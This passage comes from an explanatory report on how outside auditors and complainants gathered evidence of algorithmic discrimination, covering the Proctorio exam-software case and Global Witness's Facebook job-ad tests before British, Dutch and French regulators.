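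Who asks also matters. Meister had applied for the job and was a party to the case. A court may give less weight to a company's refusal to answer a journalist or an auditor who has no claim against it, so auditors should consider having an affected person make the request. The GDPR would not have solved Meister's problem, because she needed someone else's data.

### A student and her exam software

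A Dutch case shows what can happen after the burden shifts. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had to take exams online during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio software that checked students' faces. Pocornie said the software had trouble recognising her, logged her out several times and forced her to sit with a lamp shining in her face.

She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination. In December 2022 it ruled in an interim decision that the software had plausibly discriminated against her. This was the institute's first such finding about an algorithm, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating webcam software may have discriminated based on skin color* (2022).

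The university had not yet produced the evidence that might have cleared it. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that an outside study for Proctorio was not public and that the university had not said how long other students took to log in. The institute gave the university ten weeks to refute the suspicion.

In its final ruling, the institute accepted that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*. But it found that the university had discriminated against her in handling her complaint, according to Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*.

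This was a reasonable result for an individual complaint. Pocornie could not know what had happened to other students, while the university had the records it needed to compare her experience with theirs. The final ruling does not settle whether the software worked equally well for Black and white students in general.

### Facebook: who chooses the audience?

Outsiders have more options when they can use a system themselves. Anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook and see what kinds of people it reached, so investigators have been able to produce evidence without waiting for complaints.

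On Facebook, an advertiser can select an audience for an advertisement, which is called targeting. Facebook's algorithm then selects which members of that audience see it, which is called delivery. The first outside findings to produce results in the United States were about targeting.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later summarised this history in an internal document, the *Global Witness Facebook Advertising DPIA Briefing Paper*. In 2016, ProPublica found that advertisers could exclude people by race. Washington State's attorney general investigated and found that they could exclude African Americans, Latinos and other groups, and Facebook agreed to remove such options nationwide. In 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits from civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Advertisers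 in the US could no longer target housing, job or credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode.

These settlements did little about delivery. The US housing department alleged that even if an advertiser tried to be fair by targeting an under-represented group, Facebook's algorithm would not show those people the advertisement. Outside tests contributed to Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, which did address delivery.

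Under the settlement, Meta changed how its algorithm handles these advertisements only in the US, so people in Europe still needed their own evidence and regulators. The campaign group Global Witness told CNN (2025) it was "outrageous" that the company had not done the same elsewhere.

### Four job advertisements in Britain

In 2021, Global Witness bought Facebook advertisements for four real jobs in the UK. It used a gender-neutral image and limited the audience only to adults in the UK. It asked Facebook to find people likely to click on the link, so the algorithm chose which adults saw the ads. Global Witness published the shares of men and women who saw each ad. The last column of the table is calculated from these shares, assuming that women were 40% to 50% of Facebook's users.

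| Job | Who saw the advertisement | How much likelier that sex was to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men | 16 to 24 times |
| Pilot | 75% men | 2 to 3 times |
| Psychologist | 77% women | 3 to 5 times |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women | 19 to 29 times |

The differences are much too large to be explained by the mix of men and women on Facebook. But the test can't show whether the algorithm used people's gender directly or learned from what they had clicked on before. Facebook said its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

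That explanation may be true, but it is not necessarily a legal defence. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Evidence of unequal effects can therefore be enough to make the company respond, and a claimant doesn't have to find a gender variable in the code. Outsiders are often well placed to collect such evidence.

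Global Witness also submitted advertisements that deliberately excluded women or people over 55. Facebook approved them, and the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. The approvals were good evidence that Facebook wasn't checking advertisers' choices, but that was a separate problem from how its algorithm delivered advertisements.

### The complaint that went nowhere

In September 2021, Global Witness sent its findings to the ICO and to Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission. It told the press that it had complained to both, but what it sent the ICO was not a complaint.

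Organisations that plan a risky use of personal data have to assess the risks in advance. If they can't reduce a high risk, they must consult the regulator before they start. Global Witness submitted an assessment of its own plan to advertise jobs on Facebook. It argued that the advertisements would probably lead to discrimination and that it could do nothing about this, because only Facebook controlled delivery.

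The approach was clever because accepting the request would have required the ICO to give advice within a fixed time. The ICO's staff privately acknowledged that Facebook's targeting algorithm was a "gap in knowledge" for the regulator. But they decided that the request did not qualify, because the rules on prior consultation apply only to plans and Global Witness had already run the test advertisements in April.

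The staff passed the matter to a team that handles high-priority inquiries. The team considered whether to investigate, alongside other work on online advertising, but went no further, according to a letter from the ICO (2023) answering a freedom of information request. The ICO said it had more than 200 pages about this scoping stage but did not release them, so its reasons for stopping are not public.

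### The same method in the Netherlands and France

Global Witness repeated its tests in several countries in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives the combined results. Men were 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women were 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for jobs such as preschool teacher.

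This time Global Witness worked with local women's groups. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* reports that they filed four complaints with human rights and data protection agencies. In the Netherlands, Global Witness worked with Bureau Clara Wichmann, which brings legal cases on women's rights, and the complaint went to the institute that had ruled on Pocornie's.

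The institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated based on gender. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, describes the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. Global Witness's tests were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The institute held that Meta must monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds, and that the company had not shown it was doing so.

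According to MediaLaws, Meta also acknowledged during the proceedings that data on gender can be part of the algorithm. This falls far short of inspecting the system, but Global Witness could not have learned it by buying more test advertisements.

The French equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures that relied on Global Witness's findings. It gave Meta three months to make sure it displayed job advertisements without discrimination, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the ruling in early November.

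The complainants have had more success establishing discrimination than stopping it. The Dutch institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages. Bureau Clara Wichmann's lawyer Berty Bannor told Anadolu Agency in an October 2026 interview that the Dutch ruling had officially established the discrimination (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). As reported, neither ruling gave the complainants or an independent auditor access to the algorithm. Even a binding order can take time to have any effect, as Civio found with BOSCO.

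If Meta changes its algorithm in Europe, outsiders can check by buying the same advertisements again. With 1,000 viewers per advertisement, chance would rarely change the share of men by more than about three percentage points, far less than the original gaps. But only Meta's records could show whether the change applied to all job advertisements or just to those it recognised as tests.

### Why the results differed

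The evidence in Britain was at least as strong. Men made up 96% of the audience for the mechanic advertisement there, compared with 90.9% for similar jobs in the later tests, and the gap for childcare jobs was also larger. The complainants seem to have done better in the Netherlands mainly because they asked a different kind of question.

The Dutch institute had to decide whether Meta had discriminated, and the law required the company to answer once the tests had raised a presumption of discrimination. The ICO had to decide whether a document met the conditions for prior consultation, and then whether to spend investigators' time on the subject. It could decide both without hearing from Meta. Global Witness had raised the issue with Facebook earlier in 2021 and received no substantive reply, and the ICO's actions did not lead to one.

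This can't be the whole explanation, because Global Witness also sent its evidence to Britain's equality regulator, whose remit was much closer to the Dutch institute's. It is unclear what the equality regulator did with it. The ICO may also have had good reasons to prioritize other work.

An outside auditor who wants more than publicity should probably choose the legal route before designing the test. For a discrimination claim, that means finding an affected person or a group entitled to complain, and measuring a difference between legally protected groups. It also means asking the operator for the missing figures early enough that a refusal can become part of the evidence. If a regulator can choose whether to act, a formal complaint that names the operator and the suspected breach is harder to dismiss than a request for advice.
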